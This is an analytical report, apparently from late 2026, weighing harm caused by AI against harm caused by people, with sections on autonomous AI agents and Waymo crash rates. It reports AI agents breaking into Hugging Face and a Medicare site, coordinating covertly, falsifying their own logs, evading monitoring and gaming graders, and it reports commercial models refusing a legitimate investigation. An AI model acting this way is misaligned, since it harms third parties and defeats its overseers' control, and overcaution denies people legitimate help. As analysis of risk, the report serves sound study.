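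The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognised that this was outside their task. One acknowledged the problem, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical concerns occasionally changed what they did. One agent asked the others for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and another refused because the email would manipulate a real person, although both were already using computers that agents had broken into.

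No agent told a human. METR searched about 1,300 records and found between three and six in which an agent considered doing so. If the agents decided independently, the absence of any report would put the chance of any one of them warning a human below about 0.25%. A rate of 0.2% would still produce 2,000 warnings from a million agents. Some agents wrote that they had no way to reach anyone, which a developer could fix.

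The message board made the attack far more dangerous than 700 separate attempts would have been. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way into a company. If all 700 work alone, on average fewer than one gets in. If they share everything, there is about a 50% chance that at least one finds a way in and the others follow.

This attack is the best evidence so far that copies of a model will work together without anyone telling them to. The copies had different tasks, and often helped one another even when it didn't help with their own. But their interests hardly ever conflicted, since they were all trying to get past the same grader. OpenAI had also trained its models to work in teams for other purposes, and it believes the habit spread from that training. The attack is therefore little evidence of whether copies representing a buyer and a seller, or models from rival companies,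 would work together.

### What the attack damaged

OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also obtained some internal data, along with passwords and other credentials for the company's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) says the company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. That is the most important limit on the damage, because more than 18 million developers use the site, and an altered model could have spread to many of them.

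By July 19, OpenAI's agents had also gained administrator access to part of the company's own research systems and could read 956 stored passwords and keys, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They had got into computers rented by a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and into an account at another service. OpenAI says none of this affected its own customers' data.

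Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and brought in outside specialists. Its disclosure does not include the cost of this work. If the cleanup cost $10 million, that would be about 0.05% of what Americans reported losing to internet crime in 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called the incident the most severe the company has seen.

The attack was also slower than "machine speed" suggests. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, or one every 22 seconds. A team of human hackers working in shifts could match that pace. The slow response mattered more than the speed of the attack. Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13, but OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the attack until July 20.

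Hugging Face used AI to investigate the attack, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. The leading commercial models refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish a company studying an attack from an attacker. The refusals slowed the defence against an attack that was not itself a case of misuse, and Hugging Face had to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers.

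### How far to trust METR's account

METR did not have time to read all the records, which often ran to millions of words and word fragments for a single agent. The investigators therefore had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, do most of the reading. The copies made errors that the investigators sometimes did not notice at first, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR found no case of the copies lying but is not confident that it would have noticed.

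The agents had also experimented with falsifying their own records. METR found clear signs of this in 96 of them, about 7%. All the falsifications it found were small tests, but more skilful ones would have been harder to detect.

The investigation mostly covered July 7 to 13. It left out the later intrusion into OpenAI's systems, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators could not run the main research model themselves because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

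OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, though METR says the report omits nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. It also admits it kept in mind that a report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

These limits matter less for the basic story, which several independent records support, including Hugging Face's own logs. The agents' motives are less certain. METR reports that 97 of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour showed an interest in the grader, and 21 showed an interest in helping the others, but an AI system did this sorting and nobody checked it closely.

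### Tens of thousands of incidents

Agents were already ignoring limits before July. By May 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its permitted scope and deceived someone. METR began the list for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which studied agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The cases come from companies' published reports, private disclosures and METR's own tests. They are useful examples of what agents do, but they don't measure how often it happens.

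In September, Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. These included agents escaping from test environments, setting up message boards, hijacking websites and trying to avoid monitoring. In one case, OpenAI's agents put 53 images from ChatGPT users online. The total includes failed attempts and tests in which researchers tried to make a model misbehave.

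Companies run their models hundreds of thousands of times or more in testing, so even a low failure rate produces a number of incidents that sounds alarming.

| Share of runs with an incident | Incidents in 200,000 runs | Incidents in 1 million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200 | 1,000 |
| 1.5% | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| 5% | 10,000 | 50,000 |

The 1.5% in the table is the rate at which Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in tests it could not finish any other way. The total also depends on what counts as one incident. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident, 700 (one per misbehaving agent) or 17,600 (one per action).

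Most of the incidents did no known harm, because several things have to go wrong before anyone gets hurt. Suppose there are 20,000 incidents. If 5% of them reach a system outside the test, a fifth of those attempts succeed, and a tenth of the successes touch something valuable, only 20 do real damage. These percentages are made up. The damage could grow even if agents misbehaved no more often, because more capable agents would succeed more often and agents in ordinary use don't have a test environment around them. If half of the 20,000 incidents reached outside systems, half of those attempts succeeded, and a tenth of the successes still touched something valuable, 500 would do real damage.

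"No known harm" also depends on someone noticing the harm. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was testing the agent's abilities by having it research public spending on medicine. When the site blocked access to some of the information, the agent got around the restriction, read files that were not public and wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. OpenAI found out 54 days later, on August 11, and told the Australian government 30 days after that, in an email to a public mailbox.

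The government says it has no evidence that the agent saw anyone's medical or personal data. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and ordered an inquiry into why the government's own systems had missed the break-in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts showing that officials in Canberra were also slow.

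Australia has had much worse breaches that involved no AI agents. In 2022 hackers took personal and health insurance data on about 9.7 million people from the insurer Medibank. In 2024 a breach at MediSecure, which handled electronic prescriptions, exposed data on 12.9 million people and forced the company into administration. The OpenAI agent drew attention because nobody had asked it to break in.

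Another agent made an almost trivial mistake. Anthropic disclosed in October that its Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A credible-looking tip that named a real person could have led to an innocent person's arrest.

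### Reports from ordinary users

The incidents inside AI companies mostly come from tests. In *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Tommy Shaffer Shane, Simon Mylius and Hamish Hobbs, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, studied what agents do in everyday use. They searched screenshots and shared conversations on the social network X for signs of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour such as ignoring an instruction to stop.

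The researchers collected 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026. An AI model discarded all but 183,420, and a better model scored those from 0 to 9 for the strength of their evidence. After removing duplicates, they had 698 incidents that scored at least 5. The evidence for most of these was modest, since 516 scored exactly 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9.

The 8 went to an agent that had offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts. When matplotlib's volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not direct it to do anything like this.

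The incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Posts discussing scheming rose by a factor of only 1.7, so more talk about the subject doesn't explain the rise. Greater use of agents might explain it. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity available to run agents grows by a factor of 4.6 a year. If the number of agents had grown only that fast, there would have been about 1.7 times as many by the last month. But several popular agents came out during those months, and a growing share of that capacity probably went to them. If people used agents five times as much, the rise in incidents would not mean that any agent had become less trustworthy.

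The study cannot settle this, because nobody knows how many conversations took place without an incident. It also depends on what people choose to post on X. Employees often can't share what happens at work, and someone whose agent behaves well has little reason to post about it.

Most of the harm was small or easy to repair, but there were exceptions:

- A coding agent deleted a website's entire infrastructure, including two and a half years of students' work.
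- Another misread an instruction to clear temporary files and erased a user's whole drive, with years of photographs.
- An agent in charge of a cryptocurrency fund sent about $270,000 worth to a stranger who had asked for a tiny fraction of that.
- An agent at Amazon's cloud business deleted a system in order to rebuild it, and caused a 13-hour outage. Amazon said that a person had set the access permissions wrongly.

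Knight Capital's faulty program lost about 1,700 times as much as the cryptocurrency agent. The agents had access to much less money, which probably explains more of the difference than any caution on their part.

It is also hard to tell scheming from incompetence. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that misunderstanding could explain the worst losses at least as well as any hidden goal. The cause makes no difference to the person whose photographs are gone. But as models improve, misunderstandings should become rarer, while a model that deliberately ignores instructions could become more dangerous.

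### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

The most serious harm linked to undirected AI behaviour involves chatbots, not agents. Several people have died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. One lawsuit alleges that an OpenAI chatbot encouraged a man's paranoid beliefs before a murder-suicide.

Two of the best-known cases involve teenagers. The mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died in 2024, sued Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. The company and Google, which has close ties to it, agreed to settle in January 2026. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died in 2025, sued OpenAI. They say ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for signs of self-harm. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that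 he had been at risk before he started using it.

Chat logs record what a chatbot wrote and when, but neither the logs nor a settlement proves that the person would otherwise have lived. Chatbots have so many users that some deaths will follow conversations with them by coincidence. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's people. If ChatGPT had no effect and its users were at average risk, about 70,000 of the 727,000 people who die by suicide each year would still be users.

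This doesn't show that chatbots are harmless. In the same month, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with signs of suicidal planning or intent. If bad answers led to one extra death for every 100,000 of them, that would be 12 deaths a week, or more than 600 a year. This would raise the world total by less than 0.1%, too little to notice in the statistics. Good answers could also prevent deaths, and that effect would be just as hard to detect.

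Researchers could learn more by comparing similar users before and after a company changes how its chatbot responds to people in distress. Only the companies have the data for this. The evidence that chatbots contributed to deaths is strong in some individual cases, but until the companies share their data, nobody can say whether chatbots increase or decrease deaths overall.

### Who is to blame for the Hugging Face attack?

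OpenAI describes the attack as an example of "dangerous actions that no human directed". Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that this description is wrong and helps the company avoid responsibility. In their view, everything the agents did resulted from people's decisions about goals, safeguards and when to stop. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating, and the critics worry that the investigators will study a model's psychology instead of managers' conduct.

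The critics' best evidence is the number of chances that OpenAI missed:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to agents taking the same hacking test, and advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the software store. Staff then found that agents had taken control of it, made repairs, and restarted the tests on July 7.

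Nguyen and colleagues add that OpenAI didn't shut down the research models until July 23, and found a last copy still running on July 29. But their timeline makes the June alarm look clearer than it was, because it places the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages under June 27, while METR dates them to July 8 to 13, after the restart. In June, staff saw a smaller problem and misjudged it. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signs could have led to a faster response.

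Others criticise the design of the test. Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, told Ramesh in *When the sandbox won't hold* (2026) that OpenAI assessed the risk only at the start and should have reassessed it each time the agents gained new abilities. In NYU's *What Went Wrong*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos argues that a model will pursue its goal by any available means unless its developer trains it not to, and that competition gives companies little reason to add controls voluntarily.

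The two accounts overlap in training. OpenAI found that some agents had received rewards during training after getting around restrictions. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke into the testing system, copied the original and got a high score. Nobody at OpenAI wanted to teach this, but people had designed the rewards, so the behavior is both misalignment in the usual sense and a manufacturing fault.

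The three counting rules from the start of the report classify the attack differently. The nearest-cause rule attributes all of the damage to AI. The result under the intent rule depends on whether an AI system can have intentions. If it can, the attack was deliberate harm by AI, because the agents recognised that they had no permission and went ahead to get information they wanted. If only people can have intentions, the attack was an accident.

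Under the counterfactual rule, AI again accounts for nearly all of the damage, since human testers given an impossible task would be very unlikely to have broken into Hugging Face. But the damage probably wouldn't have happened if OpenAI had stopped the tests in June, so the rule also attributes nearly all of it to OpenAI, for a total of about 200%. The rule measures how much harm AI adds, but it can't divide the blame between a company and its product.

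*The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study of reported incidents by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists AI failures and failures of human oversight as separate kinds of unintentional harm. The attack involved both. Even if the critics are right that OpenAI's managers are responsible, the attack still counts as undirected harm because nobody asked for it.

Hugging Face's first report shows how easily an attack can be miscategorized. On July 16 the company knew that AI agents had broken in, but not whose they were, and it reported the attack to the police as it would have reported any other. Anyone counting AI incidents that week would reasonably have recorded it as misuse by an unknown criminal. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. Without that announcement, the largest known case of undirected AI harm would probably still be counted as a crime.

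## Injury and error rates where AI does a human job

To find out whether AI is more dangerous than the people it replaces, researchers compare how much harm each causes per unit of the same work, under similar conditions. A list of incidents can't show this because it leaves out the work that went well. Driving is the best case for this comparison, because governments have counted crashes and miles for decades, and driverless taxis have now driven enough miles to compare.

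Driving conditions matter as much as the number of injuries. Suppose people cause 40 injuries in 10 million miles and driverless cars cause 5 in 2 million. The driverless cars have the lower rate, at 2.5 injuries per million miles compared with 4 for people. But if they drove only on quiet streets, where people cause 2 injuries per million miles, they would be more dangerous than human drivers in the same conditions.

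### Waymo's record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver inside. Waymo publishes its crash rates next to a benchmark for human drivers in the same cities.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Waymo's crashes | Expected from people | Reduction (95% interval) |
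|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | About 182 | About 1,023 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | About 80 | About 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | About 3 | About 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

The intervals are calculated from Waymo's crash counts and treat the human benchmark as exact, although it is less certain than the counts. Waymo's researchers built the benchmark from police crash records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. They gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, then raised the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without that last adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6, and the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The researchers published the method, with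 results from 56.7 million miles, in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025.

Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404. That difference accounts for nearly half of the injury crashes Waymo avoided. The percentage reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, of which Waymo had 88 and human drivers would have had 169. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in most rear-end crashes the other driver hits the Waymo.

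### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, used a different method to compare self-driving vehicles with human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes involving self-driving vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. Sorting the crashes this way let them use police records for human drivers without guessing how many crashes people leave unreported.

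Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% lower than the human rate (interval 60% to 75%). Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (interval 68% to 89%). In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

The two methods give similar overall reductions in injuries but very different crash rates for human drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark for the city is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this difference. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area and Waymo gave more weight to the crowded districts where its cars work. Waymo's choice is fairer if its cars do face harder streets.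 But measured against Teoh and colleagues' figure, Waymo's current injury crash rate in San Francisco would be 47% below the human rate instead of 90%.

### Empty cars, easy roads and few deaths

Nearly half of the Waymo cars in those 64 crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared fairly severe crashes across all American driverless operators with similar crashes involving human drivers. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. Leaving out empty cars raised the driverless figure to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Empty cars explain much less of Waymo's lower crash rate, because airbag crashes also fell by 82%, and airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car.

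The comparison with human drivers also depends on whether miles driven without a passenger count as the same work. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, it would have about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger. That is 64% below the human benchmark, though human taxi drivers also drive many miles without a passenger.

The human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that a system can beat the average driver without driving as well as a person could. Nobody has reliable mileage data for sober, attentive drivers, but excluding the worst drivers would have to lower the benchmark by 82% to eliminate Waymo's lead.

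The cities where Waymo operates have had almost no snow, and its researchers could not adjust for the time of day. Their comparison covers only surface streets, although Waymo's cars began using freeways in 2025. In the insurance institute's sample, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. The sample therefore provides little evidence about fast rural roads. Waymo's driving was not necessarily easier, though, because slow city streets can have many crashes per mile.

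Companies also write the crash descriptions. When Jang had an AI model read them, it recognised only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the location of the damage indicated that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle. The researchers at the insurance institute may have read more carefully, but they relied on the same kind of description. Insurance claims are a partial check, because insurers have their own reasons to establish who was at fault. According to Waymo, a study with the insurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than for human drivers, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models with better safety features.

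Deaths are too rare to compare yet. In the insurance institute's data, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. Waymo's first 50 million miles had no deaths, but this means little because human drivers would have a one in three chance of no fatal crashes over that distance. Over 271 million miles, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes. If Waymo had been involved in three, that could still easily be luck, since average drivers would do at least that well about 15% of the time.

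*Data* (2026), a news report on Waymo's crashes, describes one death in federal records for the year to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit the rider and drove away. Waymo's crash rates include crashes regardless of fault, so they include some harm that human drivers caused.

### Fewer injuries, most of them involving AI

If driverless cars caused injuries at one fifth the rate of human drivers and did 90% of a country's driving, they would cause 18 injuries for every 100 that happen today. The remaining human drivers would cause 10. Total injuries would fall by 72%, and AI would cause 64% of those that remained.

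| Driving done by AI | Injuries caused by people | Injuries caused by AI | Total | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 50% | 50 | 10 | 60 | 17% |
| 83% | 17 | 17 | 33 | 50% |
| 90% | 10 | 18 | 28 | 64% |
| 99% | 1 | 20 | 21 | 95% |

AI would then cause more harm on the roads than people do, but everyone would be safer. If deaths fell in the same proportion, the world's 1.16 million road deaths a year would drop to about 325,000. Driverless cars would be responsible for 209,000 of them, about half the number of people murdered each year. A newspaper could truthfully report this as the deadliest thing AI had ever done, even though the switch to driverless cars would be saving 835,000 lives a year.

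AI's share would probably be lower than in the table, because many of Waymo's injury crashes happen when a human driver hits one of its cars. Those crashes would become rarer as fewer people drove.

Crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more of them on the road, while its crash rate per mile fell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Someone who saw only the count would conclude that the cars had become more dangerous.

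Cheap taxis could also lead to more driving. Waymo argues that total mileage would have to rise by more than 80% before its cars caused a net increase in crashes. The threshold is higher if the cars replace human drivers. At one fifth of the human crash rate, crashes would increase only if each mile people used to drive became more than five driverless miles. But if passengers would otherwise have taken a train, every driverless mile adds some risk.

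### When a whole fleet makes the same mistake

A single problem can stop many robotaxis at once, whereas a confused human driver blocks one lane. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city, where Waymo had about 1,000 cars, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation, and so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, described cars stopped in the street, some blocking one another. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

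Something similar happened in Wuhan, China, on March 31, 2026, when at least 100 driverless taxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped in traffic. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts the fleet at more than 1,000. Police reported no injuries. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, says the cars had lost contact with Baidu's servers and were programmed to stop when that happened. It also says that several drivers ran into the back of the stopped cars, and that the service was still closed 100 days later.

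Crash rates miss most of the harm caused when a power outage stalls robotaxis. If a stalled robotaxi delays an ambulance and the patient dies, crash rates don't include that death. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said that after robotaxis mishandle a blackout, regulators should demand proof that they could cope with an earthquake.

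On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between traffic cones into closed freeway lanes near San Francisco. Waymo recalled all 3,871 of its cars capable of driverless freeway trips and estimated that all of them had the defect, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator. Every car had new software by June 29. But in October and early November, Waymo's cars were involved in 11 more incidents in closed lanes, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). California barred them from its freeways on November 11. Waymo says none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or injury.

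Waymo can update all its cars at once, but finding a fix that works has taken much longer than sending one out. Waymo updated its cars in November 2025 because they were passing stopped school buses. A year later, The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that most of the known violations had happened after the update. In April 2026, Waymo restricted its whole fleet on the same day one car drove into a flooded road. In May, it still had to suspend service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

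These faults have done little damage compared with the roughly 841 injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided, by the company's benchmark. A single fault would cancel that gain if it caused injury crashes in 22% of the 3,871 recalled cars. In the country where AI does 90% of the driving, a one-day fault would cancel a year's gain only if it injured as many people as human drivers now injure in 263 days. It is hard to imagine a misread traffic cone causing that many injuries, but easier to imagine a hacker doing so by sending software to every car. Human drivers never all make the same mistake at once, so driverless cars could make almost every year safer and still make the worst possible day much worse.

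### Medicine and software

Few other jobs have comparable figures for AI and people. One of the best comparisons comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where Jessie Gommers and colleagues ran a randomised trial of about 106,000 women and reported the results in 2026. In one group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, AI decided which scans needed a second reader and marked suspicious areas. Cancers found between screenings are a good measure of what screening missed. Doctors found them in 1.55 of every 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. AI also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Radiologists still made the decisions, so the trial doesn't show how AI would perform without them.

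In software, an early comparison found more problems in work done with AI. In December 2025, CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI tools for checking code, compared 320 code changes written with AI and 150 written by people alone. The changes written with AI averaged about 1.7 times as many problems. CodeRabbit did not match the changes for difficulty, and today's models are much better at programming. But at that rate, a company that used AI to write 75% of its code would have 53% more problems than if people wrote it all, and AI would account for 84% of them. AI's share would also be high on the roads, but the total there would not rise.

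### Why driving may be a favourable case

Waymo spent more than a decade developing its system before it opened a fully driverless service to the public, and it started in sunny suburbs of Phoenix with new roads laid out on a grid. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) calls this the opposite of how companies release general AI agents, which can attempt almost anything but do few things dependably. On one test of real tax work, the best models were right 78% of the time on a single attempt but right five times in a row only 29% of the time.

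The second figure is what we would expect if every return had the same 22% chance of going wrong each time, so an accountant could not learn which ones to check. The test has no matching figure for human accountants, so it cannot show whether they make more mistakes than AI.

Many companies limit how much their agents do alone. Skorburg cites a survey in which 68% of the working agents that researchers could measure took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Keeping tasks this short makes agents safer, but the resulting safety record would be weak evidence of how safe agents are when they work alone for days.

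A driverless car has only a few controls, while an AI agent can use any system its passwords open. The car's mistakes usually become obvious within seconds, but an agent's can go unnoticed for weeks, as OpenAI's did in Australia. Driverless taxi companies must report crashes to a federal regulator and can lose their permits over a bad record, as Cruise did in 2023. The fleets still operating are therefore safer than a random sample of driverless cars would be. A firm that gives an agent access to its accounts usually needs no permit, and nobody counts how many tasks agents complete safely.

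Even within driving, a good record on one kind of road did not guarantee good driving on another. Waymo's cars had a long record on city streets before they began carrying passengers on freeways, and the company then had to stop freeway trips twice within a year. Waymo has not published a freeway comparison with human drivers, so it is unknown whether its cars drove worse than people there. Human drivers also have fatal crashes in difficult conditions. Nearly 900 people a year die in crashes in American roadwork zones, almost all with human drivers. If moving from streets to freeways exposed new faults in a system built only to drive, a good record at one office task is weak evidence that a general agent will be safe at another.

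## What experts and forecasters expect

Hardly any survey asks experts whether AI will cause more harm than people. Researchers usually ask how bad a particular AI risk could get, how likely AI is to kill a large part of humanity, or when AI will be able to do some kind of work. The probability estimates range from a fraction of 1% to more than 20%, and much of that range comes from differences between the questions.

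### A panel of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and read one another's anonymous answers and reasons in between. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, with 272 experts from 37 countries. It covered 24 kinds of AI risk, and each expert rated only the kinds they knew well. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

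A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable harm that can't be measured in money, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts made one set of estimates assuming that governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks, and another assuming that they took practical, cost-effective ones. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

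| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance with cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers only harm in which a person uses AI as a weapon, so it is the closest category to serious misuse. "Dangerous capabilities" covers mass harm from what AI can do, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident, so its similar score doesn't mean that AI acting alone is as dangerous as AI used by criminals. A separate category, AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's, is a better match for harm that no person directs. The experts gave it about a 17% chance of catastrophe,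 or 9% with new measures. That is slightly lower than for misuse, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

The categories also overlap. Competition can cause deaths indirectly by pushing companies to release unsafe systems. One expert put the chance of catastrophe from weak regulation at 40%, partly because they expected weak regulation to lead to racing and unsafe releases. The same disaster could therefore count under several headings. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more, but if they all described the same disaster, it could be as low as 22%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for the combined chance, and they warn readers not to infer it.

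The $100 billion threshold is much easier to reach than the threshold of a million deaths. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $14 million, so $100 billion is equivalent to about 7,000 deaths. An expert thinking about computer crime could therefore have in mind a catastrophe 140 times smaller than the one a colleague thinking about pandemics had in mind.

The sample probably leans towards concern. The researchers invited 826 experts directly or through colleagues, and 20% took part. Others volunteered through a public form. People who worry about AI are more likely to accept an invitation or volunteer, and the experts were rating their own specialities. Only nine said they worked for a leading AI company.

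### Why a share of risks is not a share of harm

Saeri and colleagues took their 24 categories from the AI Risk Repository, which by then contained 1,725 risks collected from 74 earlier lists. The first version, from 2024, contained 777 risks. Its researchers attributed 51% of them to a decision or action by an AI system and 34% to a decision or action by people.

Counting the entries in a catalogue of risks doesn't show whether AI will cause more harm than people, because each entry counts once, however much damage it describes. Suppose a catalogue has ten entries. Nine describe AI mistakes that each kill 100 people a year, and the tenth describes a weapon that people build with AI and that kills 9,100 a year. AI would then cause 90% of the risks but only 9% of the deaths.

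The number of entries also depends on which risks interest the people who write such lists, and the coding depends on their wording. "AI floods the internet with false stories" would be coded as caused by AI, while "propagandists use AI to flood the internet with false stories" would be coded as caused by people, though both could describe the same campaign. The repository also lists only risks from AI, so it leaves out nearly all the harm people cause without AI.

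### Where the two sides part

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used AI models to analyze what guests on the Lex Fridman interview podcast said about AI risk between 2018 and March 2026. The models listed the premises behind each conclusion, including unstated ones. The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. The models classified the two conclusions as incompatible in 82% of the 9,182 pairs.

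On the whole, the two sides disagreed more about what to expect than about present facts. About 40% of the underlying disagreements were about cause and effect, and 26% were about what will happen. Only 19% were about present facts, although facts made up 39% of the premises. Another 11% were about values.

Eight speakers argued that the danger is human misuse, not autonomous AI. They reasoned that AI systems are tools without a will of their own and that people decide to use them for surveillance, manipulation or weapons, so any threat to civilisation must come from people. The pessimists did not deny that people would misuse AI, but they rejected the idea that misuse is the only danger. Seven of them feared that a few states or companies would use AI to control whole populations, and three feared that it would help people who want to kill as many others as possible.

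The next point of dispute is where an AI system's goals come from. Five optimists argued that people seek dominance because evolution favoured it, whereas engineers design AI and need not give it that drive. Twelve pessimists held, much as Dung does, that AI could harm people without such a drive, because people could get in the way of almost any goal.

The Hugging Face attack supports part of the pessimists' argument. The agents had no evolved urge to dominate anyone, but the goal of satisfying a grader was enough to make them break into a company. That goal is far from seeking control of humanity, so the attack does not settle the larger disagreement.

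These counts show how often an argument came up on one podcast, whose host chose the guests. They don't show how many experts believe it, and many of the interviews took place before agents could do much. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they did not check how the models compared speakers.

### AI beside nuclear war and pandemics

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biology. Participants made forecasts alone and then in teams, and earned rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved others' forecasts. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's people within five years. The table gives the median forecasts for the period to 2100, with specialists forecasting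 the risk from their own field.

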